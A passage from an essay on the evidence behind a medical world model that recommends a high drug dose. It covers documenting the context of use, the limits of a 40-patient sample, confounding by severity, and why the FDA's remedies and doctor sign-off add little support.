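The file should state the context of use precisely because, as Fan and colleagues note, researchers apply the name "medical world model" to systems with very different actions and purposes. It should also state when nurses graded severity, how doctors chose the 40 patients, which kinds of patient are missing, and how strong a hidden cause would have to be to change the result. It should name the person who can withdraw the recommendation.

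The high dose misses the pass mark even before any correction, because the lower end of its interval is 77%. Correcting for severity then removes its advantage. The developer can't run an independent test either. If it kept ten of the 40 patients for testing, only two or three would be severe cases, and all ten would come from the same hospital and reflect the same doctors' choices.

Most of the FDA's remedies do not make the recommendation better supported. A different model would learn from the same 40 patients, and more rigorous tests would only measure the gap more exactly. Requiring a doctor's approval does not reduce the model's influence when the doctor has no other evidence about the dose. More evidence would help, but it has to come from new patients or from studies elsewhere.

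The developer can also change the context of use. The same model might forecast survival on the standard dose, for which it has thousands of cases and the hospital can check its forecasts without acting on them. The file doesn't justify giving the high dose, but it could support an application to study it. An ethics committee needs to see genuine doubt about which dose is better, and an estimate that drops from 93% to 31% when one assumption changes is good evidence of that doubt.
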